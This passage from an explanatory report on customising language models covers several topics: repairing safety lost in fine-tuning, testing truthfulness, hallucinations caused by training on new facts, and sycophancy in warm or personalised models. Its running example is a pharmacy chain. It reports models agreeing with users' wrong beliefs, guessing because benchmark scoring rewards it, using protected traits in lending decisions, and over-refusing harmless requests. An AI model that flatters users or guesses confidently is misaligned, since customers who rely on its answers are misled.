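|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
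| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After weight repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

Strong steering of the later layers, where the damage seemed to be, made the decisions much worse. Gentler steering of early layers avoided that. The general refusal rate ended up higher than the original model's, but the assistant still relied on protected traits in five out of six answers to the lending requests, so no lender could responsibly release it. The lending percentages are also consistent with a test of only 24 prompts. If the test was that small, repair and steering together restored only two refusals.

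**The prompt template** is much easier to change. It consists of the markers and standing instructions that the software puts around each message, and a customiser may use one version for training and another for release. Lyu and colleagues, in a 2024 paper cited by Asif and Amiri, recommend training without a safety instruction and adding one when the model goes into use. If the instruction appeared during training beside hundreds of answers that comply with users' requests, the model might learn to ignore it.

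Leaving out the chat markers weakened refusals on SORRY-Bench, and it can also weaken them in a fine-tuned model. In a test with altered decoding settings, a medical version of Llama 2 fulfilled 1.4 per cent of harmful requests with its normal chat markers and 18.4 per cent without them. A customiser can therefore make a model less safe by connecting it to software that formats messages differently. Changing the template costs almost nothing, but a safety instruction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as it did with the smaller MedGemma model. The pharmacy chain should try several templates on its paired tests before it pays for anything more complicated.

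### Comparing families on the same models

Seth and colleagues also ran methods from three of the families on the same fine-tuned models and scored them with the same seven safety tests. They left out steering because it produces no repaired weights. The table gives the average refusal rate for the best method in each family.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety vector | Constrained training | Unlearning |
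|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector was enough where fine-tuning had done little harm, but it did not fully repair the badly damaged models. Constrained training had an advantage because it repeated the fine-tuning from the original model, whereas the other two families of methods started from the damaged one.

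Constrained training also improved task accuracy compared with the drifted models, by 8.9 points in maths and 10.1 points in law. This could happen if ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights in a direction that harmed both safety and accuracy. A different method, SCRUB, reduced maths accuracy to zero, which a safety test alone would not have detected.

Results varied greatly within each family of methods. Seven other constrained-training methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and left refusal rates of no more than 22 per cent across model families. Each result in the table comes from a single run, and picking the best method of each family after seeing the scores makes all three method families look better than a customiser should expect.

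Seth and colleagues use these results to recommend methods according to how much access a company has to the model. A company that controls the training should start with constrained training. One that has only a finished model should try a quick weight repair first, then Safe LoRA or unlearning if the repair falls short. If nobody can change the weights, the remaining options are steering and filters. Fine-tuning on the pharmacy chain's 500 exchanges takes so little time that a weight repair would save little, so the chain might as well train again with a penalty. The SafeTune library's licence also forbids commercial use without a separate agreement, though it allows evaluation and audit.

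### Two repairs from November 2026

Two papers published in November 2026 propose repairs that need no training and no aligned reference model other than the original. Both calculate a refusal direction and build it into the weights of the fine-tuned model. This direction is the model's average activations on harmful prompts minus its average activations on harmless ones.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, calculate the direction v once from the original and add this to a weight matrix W:

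ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The edit increases the part of the matrix's output that already points along the refusal direction, v. If that part is 5 and λ is 0.2, it becomes 6, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. The change has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update, so a company can store it in a small file, attach it to any model fine-tuned from the same original, and remove it if it causes trouble. Calculating the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics processor.

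The researchers tested it on public models that other people had fine-tuned, which is closer to real practice than repairing models made for the experiment. They also ran SafetyLock and RESTA on the same eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Version | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
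|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned, average | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |

On average, the adapter made the models more resistant to harmful requests than the original model, but lowered their scores on harmless ones by about two points. RESTA improved safety less but left the models answering slightly more harmless requests. However, three of the eight models scored worse overall with the adapter than without it. One of the eight was the pretrained Llama model, which never had the original's safety training.

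The side effects were greater on a larger model. On four descendants of Qwen3.5-27B, resistance to harmful requests rose from 52.7 to 58.3, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 41.1 to 33.5 and general ability from 43.0 to 40.5. The harmless prompts used to calculate the direction also made a large difference. For one Llama model, replacing them with ordinary instructions from Alpaca changed a 4.8-point loss on harmless requests to a 1.2-point gain.

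Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, try to avoid such side effects by making the edit respond mainly to harmful input. Their method, SPECTRA, runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and finds the directions in which each chosen matrix responds most strongly to them. It then strengthens the refusal direction r only in proportion to that response:

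new output = old output + α (r · harmful part of the old output) r

For a harmless request, the harmful part should be small, so the output should hardly change. They tested it on five public models.

| Model | Harmful requests in its own field fulfilled, before and after | Task accuracy, before and after | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | 41.7% → 41.7% | +0.2 points |
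| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 65.2% → 63.0% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.0% | 66.7% → 70.0% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | 52.5% → 52.5% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 68.0% → 66.7% | +1.3 points |

These are good results for a company with no medical, legal or financial safety data, because the repair used none. The three Llama models had not become less likely to refuse direct requests on a general test, so the table shows better protection within a field more than recovery of lost safety. The Gemma finance model improved most, but its score on a reading comprehension test fell from 91 to 86 per cent.

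The false-refusal figures are less reassuring than they look. Chhabra and colleagues measured them on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. Han and Takahashi used harmless requests that sound dangerous, and even the original Llama model refused most of them. A pharmacy's customers ask many such questions. SPECTRA also needs different settings for each model, and the researchers adjusted them to obtain the published results.

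### Why the published scores do not give a ranking

Comparing results across these papers is not a reliable way to choose the best method, because the same method can do very well in one paper and barely help in another. LISA was among the safest methods in *Shape it Up!*, yet it was one of the seven that barely helped in the comparisons by Seth and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues reported almost no over-refusal from SafetyLock, whereas Han and Takahashi found that it nearly halved the score for answering harmless requests. Han and Takahashi used much smaller models and a fixed steering strength, so their retest does not refute the original result, but it does show that the result may not carry over to another model.

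The papers report different amounts of damage to repair. In experiments by Asif and Amiri, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 36 per cent of AdvBench's harmful requests after LoRA training on school maths. When Seth and colleagues trained the same model on maths, its average refusal rate fell by only 2.8 points. A method tested on a badly damaged model has more room to show a large improvement.

Papers also differ in the judges they use. Han and Takahashi used three judge models and took the majority verdict, but all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of answers. When they relied on a single judge, their own adapter sometimes appeared to reduce safety instead of improving it. A gap of a few points between papers that used different judges therefore means very little. Researchers also tend to know their own method better than the ones they compare it with, and may tune it more carefully.

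### Over-refusal and further training

Most of these studies treat more refusals as more safety. In the comparison by Seth and colleagues, unlearning raised a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 13.6 per cent to 99.1 per cent, far above the original model's 78.1 per cent. That may be a real improvement, or the model may have learned to refuse anything that sounds alarming. Their library can test for this with 1,320 harmless requests, but they report no results from that test.

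Task scores cannot replace the paired tests, because a model has little opportunity to refuse in a multiple-choice exam. SafeMERGE left the clinical assistant's exam results intact, but when Chhabra and colleagues applied it to their five models, false refusals on ordinary instructions rose by 11 to 19 points. If the pharmacy chain repairs its assistant, it should run the paired tests again and look at the harmless half first.

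These studies also do not show whether a repair survives the next round of fine-tuning, which Seth and colleagues list as an open question. They cite a study in which light fine-tuning brought back hazardous behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. A repair may be lost in the same way, because the training loss does not reward preserving it, just as it did not reward preserving the original refusals. A company that updates its assistant every few months should expect to repeat the repair after each update.

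Repairs stored in a separate file make this easier, because the company can detach the repair, train the model and reattach it. But the old repair may not fit the new model as well. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of their fine-tuned Llama models with the original's, on a scale where 1 means identical, and found values from 0.18 to 1.00. These values did not predict which models the adapter would help, so the company has to repeat its tests after every update.

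## Keeping a customised model truthful

A repaired assistant may decline every dangerous request and still tell a parent the wrong dose. Refusal tests do not count that as a failure, because the parent asked a harmless question and got a polite answer. The pharmacy chain therefore needs separate tests for truthfulness.

### Four qualities to test separately

A single truthfulness score would hide the different ways an assistant can get facts wrong. An assistant that accurately summarises last year's leaflet for a medicine may still be wrong about the medicine if the leaflet is out of date. Another may give the right dose when asked plainly, then agree with a customer who suggests a different one.

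**Factual accuracy** means the model's statements are true. SimpleQA tests it with short questions that each have one right answer, and sorts the replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. WildHalu tests longer answers by asking models to describe 500 real-world subjects. Software splits each description into claims, looks for evidence on the web, and reports the share of claims that the evidence supports.

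**Faithfulness to supplied documents** means that the documents support every claim in an answer. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding gives a model a long document and a request. Judge models check whether the answer addresses the request, then whether the document supports its claims. The first check is necessary because an answer that says almost nothing could easily pass the second.

**Admission of ignorance** means that the model declines a question when it has no good answer. UnknownBench mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented words. It measures the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and the share of its refusals that are for unanswerable questions. The pharmacy chain could write its own version with questions about medicines that do not exist.

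**Resistance to a user's mistaken belief** is the opposite of sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) test it by asking the same question with and without a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. They measure how much the error rate changes.

Many studies still rely on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 2021 that invite common misconceptions. It was important because it showed that the largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned popular falsehoods better. But a customised model is more likely to get a product detail wrong than to repeat a common misconception, and the multiple-choice version doesn't let a model answer "I don't know". The questions have also been public for five years, so they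 may be in a model's training data.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA can miss. One of its training methods raised the share of supported claims in a model's biographies of real people from 36.0 to 56.2 per cent, but raised the model's TruthfulQA score only from 54.4 to 55.5. The questions are more useful when models answer in their own words, as Ibrahim and colleagues had them do, but they still test only one of the four qualities.

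### Training on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it wrong about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). A hallucination is a plausible falsehood, and in their study it means a wrong answer to a question the model could previously answer.

The researchers first had to find out what the model knew. They took questions about people, places and works from a public database and asked PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

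| Category | Most probable answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, keeping the size of the dataset constant, and tested it on facts that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm. The damage came as the model went on to learn them, and a simple formula fitted the results well:

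test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the dataset consists of unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point to 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs.

That average understates the damage, because the test included many questions the model could never have answered. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 epochs. After equally long training on highly known facts, accuracy on those facts was 98.4 per cent. The errors also spread to kinds of question that did not appear in the training data. For example, training on the locations of obscure places could make the model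 give wrong answers about who founded a company.

The study used one model and short answers, but later researchers have found the same effect in other models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell to 78. It stayed at about 96 per cent when the researchers left out the unknown facts. LoRA did not prevent the loss at any rank they tried.

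To investigate the cause, they also taught the model invented facts. When the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the model began making mistakes about real cities. When the names were random strings of characters, the model could learn a million facts with almost no forgetting. New facts therefore seem to interfere with similar old ones, rather than filling up the model's capacity. A catalogue of new medicines would be likely to cause this problem if their names resembled those of existing medicines.

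Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that even a few facts unknown to the model can do serious harm if they are the only facts of their kind in the dataset. They used invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. A few unknown degree subjects did much more damage when they were the only ones in the data than when familiar degree subjects appeared beside them. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training reversed much of the damage.

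Becker and colleagues looked for the effect in ordinary conversations, where an answer may contain a dozen claims. They built three versions of a training set, in which the model could already recall all, half or none of the factual claims. The share of supported claims in biographies was 51.8 per cent after training on the all-familiar version, 39.5 per cent after the half-familiar version and 39.1 per cent after the all-unfamiliar version. The half-familiar version therefore did about as much harm as the all-unfamiliar one, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline. A customiser should not assume that a dataset is safe because most of its facts are familiar.

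### What to keep out of the training data

These results strengthen the case for supplying facts by retrieval and using fine-tuning for format, tone and task skill. They also apply to fine-tuning data that contains facts only incidentally. The pharmacy chain wants to use its 500 exchanges to teach the assistant how to handle a query, but the exchanges also contain facts that a general model is unlikely to have learned, such as which branch closes at six and what is in an own-brand cough syrup.

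The chain can keep these exchanges without training the model to memorise the facts in them. If the prompt of each training example includes the relevant leaflet or branch record, the model can copy the fact from there. Becker and colleagues likewise count a claim as a test of the model's knowledge only if the prompt does not already contain it. Including these documents would also make the training prompts look like the ones the assistant will receive in use.

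Stopping training early limits the damage from any unfamiliar facts that remain. Gekhman and colleagues recommend deciding when to stop by checking accuracy on separate questions, rather than fixing the number of epochs. But safety may recover only later, as it did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models, so the chain should compare checkpoints on both accuracy and safety.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

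Language models produce some falsehoods even before anyone customises them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining makes errors about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, unavoidable because there is no pattern from which a model could work them out. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

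Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give it no credit for doing so. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and the tenth gave it partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right. Model B answers only 50, gets 45 right, and responds "I don't know" to the rest.

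| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 3 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 45 − 3 × 5 = 30 |

Model A wins on accuracy, but a pharmacy would much rather have model B, which misinforms 5 customers instead of 40.

The right penalty depends on how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

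p − (1 − p) L

from answering. This is more than 0, the score for declining, only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, set t = L ÷ (1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1, 75 per cent gives 3, and 90 per cent gives 9. The two models above tie at a penalty of about 0.43, which corresponds to a threshold of 30 per cent. Model B is therefore the better choice for any use where an answer should be more than 30 per cent likely to be right.

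The pharmacy chain could use a threshold of 75 per cent for questions about stock, where a mistake means a wasted journey for the customer. For questions about doses, it might use 99 per cent, so that one wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones. It should apply the same scoring when it compares checkpoints, because choosing by accuracy favours the checkpoint that guesses most.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on four leading models from late 2025. They had each model answer SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, compare its two answers, and decline to answer if the two disagreed. The figures for wrong answers in the table are derived from their published scores.

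| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. It also adds computation, since each question needs two answers and a comparison.

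A simpler step is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1 and no consistency check, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero even with the rule in the prompt, so they would have done better by declining every question. A customiser can put a confidence threshold in the system prompt but cannot rely on the model to follow it.

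Scoring does not explain every falsehood, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and declined is crude. A good pharmacist often does something between answering and declining, such as giving the general rule and asking about the customer's other medicines.

### A warmer tone and more errors

Many organisations customise a model only to change how it sounds. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this affects accuracy. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations for two epochs.

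The warm models made more errors on all four tests. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers checked its judgements against human ones.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent on plain questions, and these rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above that average.

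Customers rarely ask plain questions, though. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Someone who writes "I'm feeling really low, and I think it's fine to take both cold remedies together" does both, and the warm model is more likely than the original to agree.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth itself was responsible.

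- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school maths, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also declined AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm answers were shorter, and shorter answers contained more errors. After adjusting for length, the rise was still 7.0 points.
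- **Fine-tuning of any kind.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original's to 13 points lower.
- **Prompting.** Asking for warmth in a system prompt caused a smaller and less consistent loss, although Qwen still lost up to 14 points when users suggested wrong answers.

The cold-style control is the most convincing because it used the same conversations and a similar rewriting process. It leaves little doubt that the warm style caused the errors, but it does not show why. One possible reason is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and a model trained on their text learns both habits.

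The findings may not apply equally to every product, because the models date from 2024 and commercial developers use more elaborate training. Commercial developers still make similar mistakes, though. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give, though they did not test this.

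If the pharmacy chain wants a friendlier assistant, it should try a system prompt first. It can then ask the assistant each leaflet question in four versions: plain, with a wrong belief, with an expression of distress, and with both. The safety tests in this study found nothing wrong, and the plain questions alone would not have shown the full damage.

### Personal information in the prompt

An assistant can also become more sycophantic when it has information about the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced PRISK, a benchmark that tests models with and without such information. PRISK supplies the information through the prompt, without retraining the models, as a profile of ten attributes (such as age, health and preferences), passages from invented earlier conversations, or both.

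PRISK measures three effects. The first is irrelevant personalisation, such as mentioning a user's divorce in the answer to a maths question. The second is a narrower range of suggestions, measured by how many useful options the answer leaves out. The third is sycophancy, which covers siding with users who are clearly at fault and giving up a neutral position to match a user's preferences. Across 13 models, scores fell by an average of 45.9 per cent for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7 per cent for range of suggestions and 61.7 per cent for sycophancy.

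The table shows resistance to sycophancy for five of the models, on a scale where 100 is best.

| Model | No personal information | Profile | Profile and earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 46.5 | 44.9 |

The content of the profile caused much of this. When the researchers reversed a user's stated preference, 94.8 per cent of the answers switched to the opposite position. Profiles also lowered accuracy on standard reasoning and knowledge questions by up to 4.3 points.

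The size of the falls partly reflects how PRISK scores sycophancy. It compares the personalised answer with a general one and penalises any drift towards the user's preferences, even when the change is sensible, such as recommending tablets to a customer who prefers them to syrup. The measured loss of accuracy is smaller but much easier to interpret, because the right answers to those questions are the same for every user.

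Wang and colleagues asked models to first consider whether the personal information was necessary to answer. This nearly eliminated irrelevant personalisation in some models, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0. It worked less well on sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 when it had no personal information. Leaving out personal information that the answer does not need is more reliable. The pharmacy assistant needs a customer's age and other medicines to answer a dosing question, but not their opinion of vaccines.

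### Training on what the model can recall

If unfamiliar claims in training data encourage falsehoods, a customiser can try to remove those claims. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 3,468 general conversations. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps.

1. A stronger model splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
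2. The model that they are about to train answers each question twice, without seeing the claim.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce a matching answer and no more than two produce a contradictory one.
4. The stronger model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

About 79 per cent of the factual claims passed. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on each version of the data and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

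| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Written by the model itself | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Claims removed where the model had low confidence | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported claims from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones, and the model refused to write half the biographies. Most, but not all, of those refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. The model also refused 30 of 541 requests in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

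The confidence filter, an earlier method called UNIT, did less to reduce falsehoods but kept almost all the true claims. It may suit a company that cannot accept many refusals. Training on the model's own answers did not help, although the same approach limited safety drift in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. A model's own answers start in a familiar way, but they can contain its mistakes.

Kaplan and colleagues leave the data unchanged and protect existing knowledge during training. They first train the model for one epoch on familiar facts, save a copy, and then penalise changes in its predictions relative to that copy. In their main experiment, this reduced the loss on well-known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The other option is to train only the attention layers, so that the model learns the task but almost none of the new facts.

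They repeated both methods on 15,000 general instructions from Alpaca. A judge model compared the answers with reference answers to measure helpfulness.

| Training | Answers preferred by the judge | Fall in accuracy on known facts from its peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 7.4 points |
| Penalty for changed predictions | 52.3% | 1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 0.9 points |

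The penalty required extra computation to run a second copy of the model, but it did not reduce measured helpfulness. This makes it the more attractive choice for a company that controls its own training, although the table covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

Preference training and reinforcement learning can also reduce falsehoods. When Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of Olmo 3, the share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7 per cent after supervised training to 45.7 per cent after DPO and 51.8 per cent after reinforcement learning. The model also refused more often, with 9 refusals out of 500 after supervised training, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning. On WildHalu, where it refused much less often, the share of supported claims barely changed. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from refusing to answer the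 hardest questions.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions in the training data and changing their answers to "I don't know". The figures below are per 100 test questions and are derived from their results at the best stopping point.

| Training data | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
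| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model lost about 7 right answers but avoided 35 wrong ones. That is worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one, which is true of almost any question about medicines. Accuracy on the questions it answered also stayed at 61.8 per cent after 50 epochs, so the new labels prevented the damage that longer training had caused.

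A model can learn to decline too many questions. On one part of UnknownBench, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 51 to 79 per cent. The published figures imply that the share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from 24 to 47 per cent. This is the same problem as over-refusal in safety training, and paired tests expose it in the same way.

The labels are valid only for the model that produced them, because another model will have learned different facts. A company that changes its base model has to sort the questions again. Generating 170 answers per question takes a lot of computation for a large dataset, but 500 exchanges would need only 85,000 short answers.

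### Answering from documents

Supplying the right document is the most direct remedy for missing facts. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured a large rise in correct answers to harmful questions, which was a failure in that setting, but a pharmacy wants the same effect for questions about its leaflets.

A model that uses retrieval can still add claims from memory, and training can make this more or less likely. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thulke and others, who removed training examples whose answers went beyond the retrieved passages and found that the resulting model was more faithful to its sources. The pharmacy chain should therefore compare each training answer with the document in its prompt and delete anything the document does not support, even if it is true.

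Strict grounding also makes a model less helpful. Some models refuse harmless questions that their documents answer, as Gemma-7B did in the tests by An and colleagues. An assistant that keeps strictly to its leaflets also cannot help with anything they omit. When the search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or admit that it does not know, which is why Kalai and colleagues argue that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess.

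The chain can train and test for this by asking the assistant twice whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, each time with a different leaflet. If the leaflet contains the answer, the assistant should give it. If the leaflet does not mention pregnancy, the assistant should tell the customer so and pass the question to a pharmacist.

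## Training a model to be safer and testing whether it generalises

The remedies described so far mostly try to keep a customised model as safe as the one its developer released, but sometimes the released model is not safe enough for the job. Before any fine-tuning, the model behind Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant used traits such as sex or religion in two-thirds of its answers to unfair lending requests. A lender would have to make it safer than the original, then check that the improvement extends to requests not included in the training.

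### Scale AI's work on Nemotron

On 1 December 2026, Scale AI published results of safety training on Nemotron 3.5, a family of open-weight models from NVIDIA. Scale AI used paired tests to measure four of the risks in the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance.

Scale AI gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency with an isolated network. The analyst asks a model to summarise public reports about an accident at a chemical plant and then, supposedly for a training exercise, asks how to cause one. Such a network has no provider's filter, so the model itself has to answer the first request and decline the second.

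**Dangerous requests.** Scale AI used its own benchmark for threats to national security and public safety, introduced in *FORTRESS* (2025). The benchmark's 500 dangerous prompts give a risk score, and 500 similar but harmless prompts give an over-refusal score. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. According to Scale Labs, which publishes the leaderboard, a panel of judge models marks each answer against criteria specific to that prompt.

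The company started with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts from the company's red team. It then added synthetic tasks with written-out reasoning and finished with DPO. The table compares the results with those of three models from the 2025 paper. The comparison is approximate because the prompts and judges may have changed since then.

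| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, before training | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| After supervised training only | 20.8 | No increase |
| After all the training | 15.3 | 12.5 |

Supervised training achieved almost half of the reduction in risk without adding refusals. The later stages achieved the rest, but the model also refused about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not drop.

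The value of the later stages depends on what users ask. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant receives 20 dangerous requests a month and 1,000 harmless ones that sound alarming. If the scores held for these requests and the risk score were the share of dangerous requests answered, the later stages would prevent about one harmful answer a month but refuse 45 more harmless requests. A pharmacy might accept that trade-off if the harmful answer could include a lethal dose, but the owner of a coding assistant probably would not.

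These Nemotron scores are for the model with reasoning switched on, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. With reasoning off, training cut the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, which was still higher than the untrained model's score with reasoning on. A company that switches reasoning off to save money could lose more safety than the training added.

**Profiling.** Scale AI's own test for this risk contains 260 requests to profile people, each paired with a lawful request for the same task without the profiling. For example, asking a model to rank job candidates by interview score is lawful, but asking it to also mark which candidates are probably foreign-born is profiling. A model could refuse to sort candidates by religion and still favour some names over others, so another part of the test changes only a name, a stated trait or a school in a person's file and checks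 whether the model's decision changes.

The company trained a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with reinforcement learning. Reasoning was off throughout.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling requests declined at the first try | 8% | 59% |
| Lawful twins completed | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In tenant screening and enforcement, two areas that Scale AI had left out of the training data, the trained model declined 54 per cent of profiling requests. This is close to the overall figure, so the model seems to have learned something about profiling in general. The results on the lawful twins show that it did not simply become reluctant to rank people, although it did refuse slightly more harmless requests on one separate test of over-refusal.

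The trained model still complied with about two in five profiling requests, and a recruiter whose request fails can reword it and try again. An employer would need further controls, such as a filter and a person who reviews the rankings. The training took 27 hours of graphics-processor time, which cost about $186. Writing the 260 pairs and deciding how to score the answers probably cost far more.

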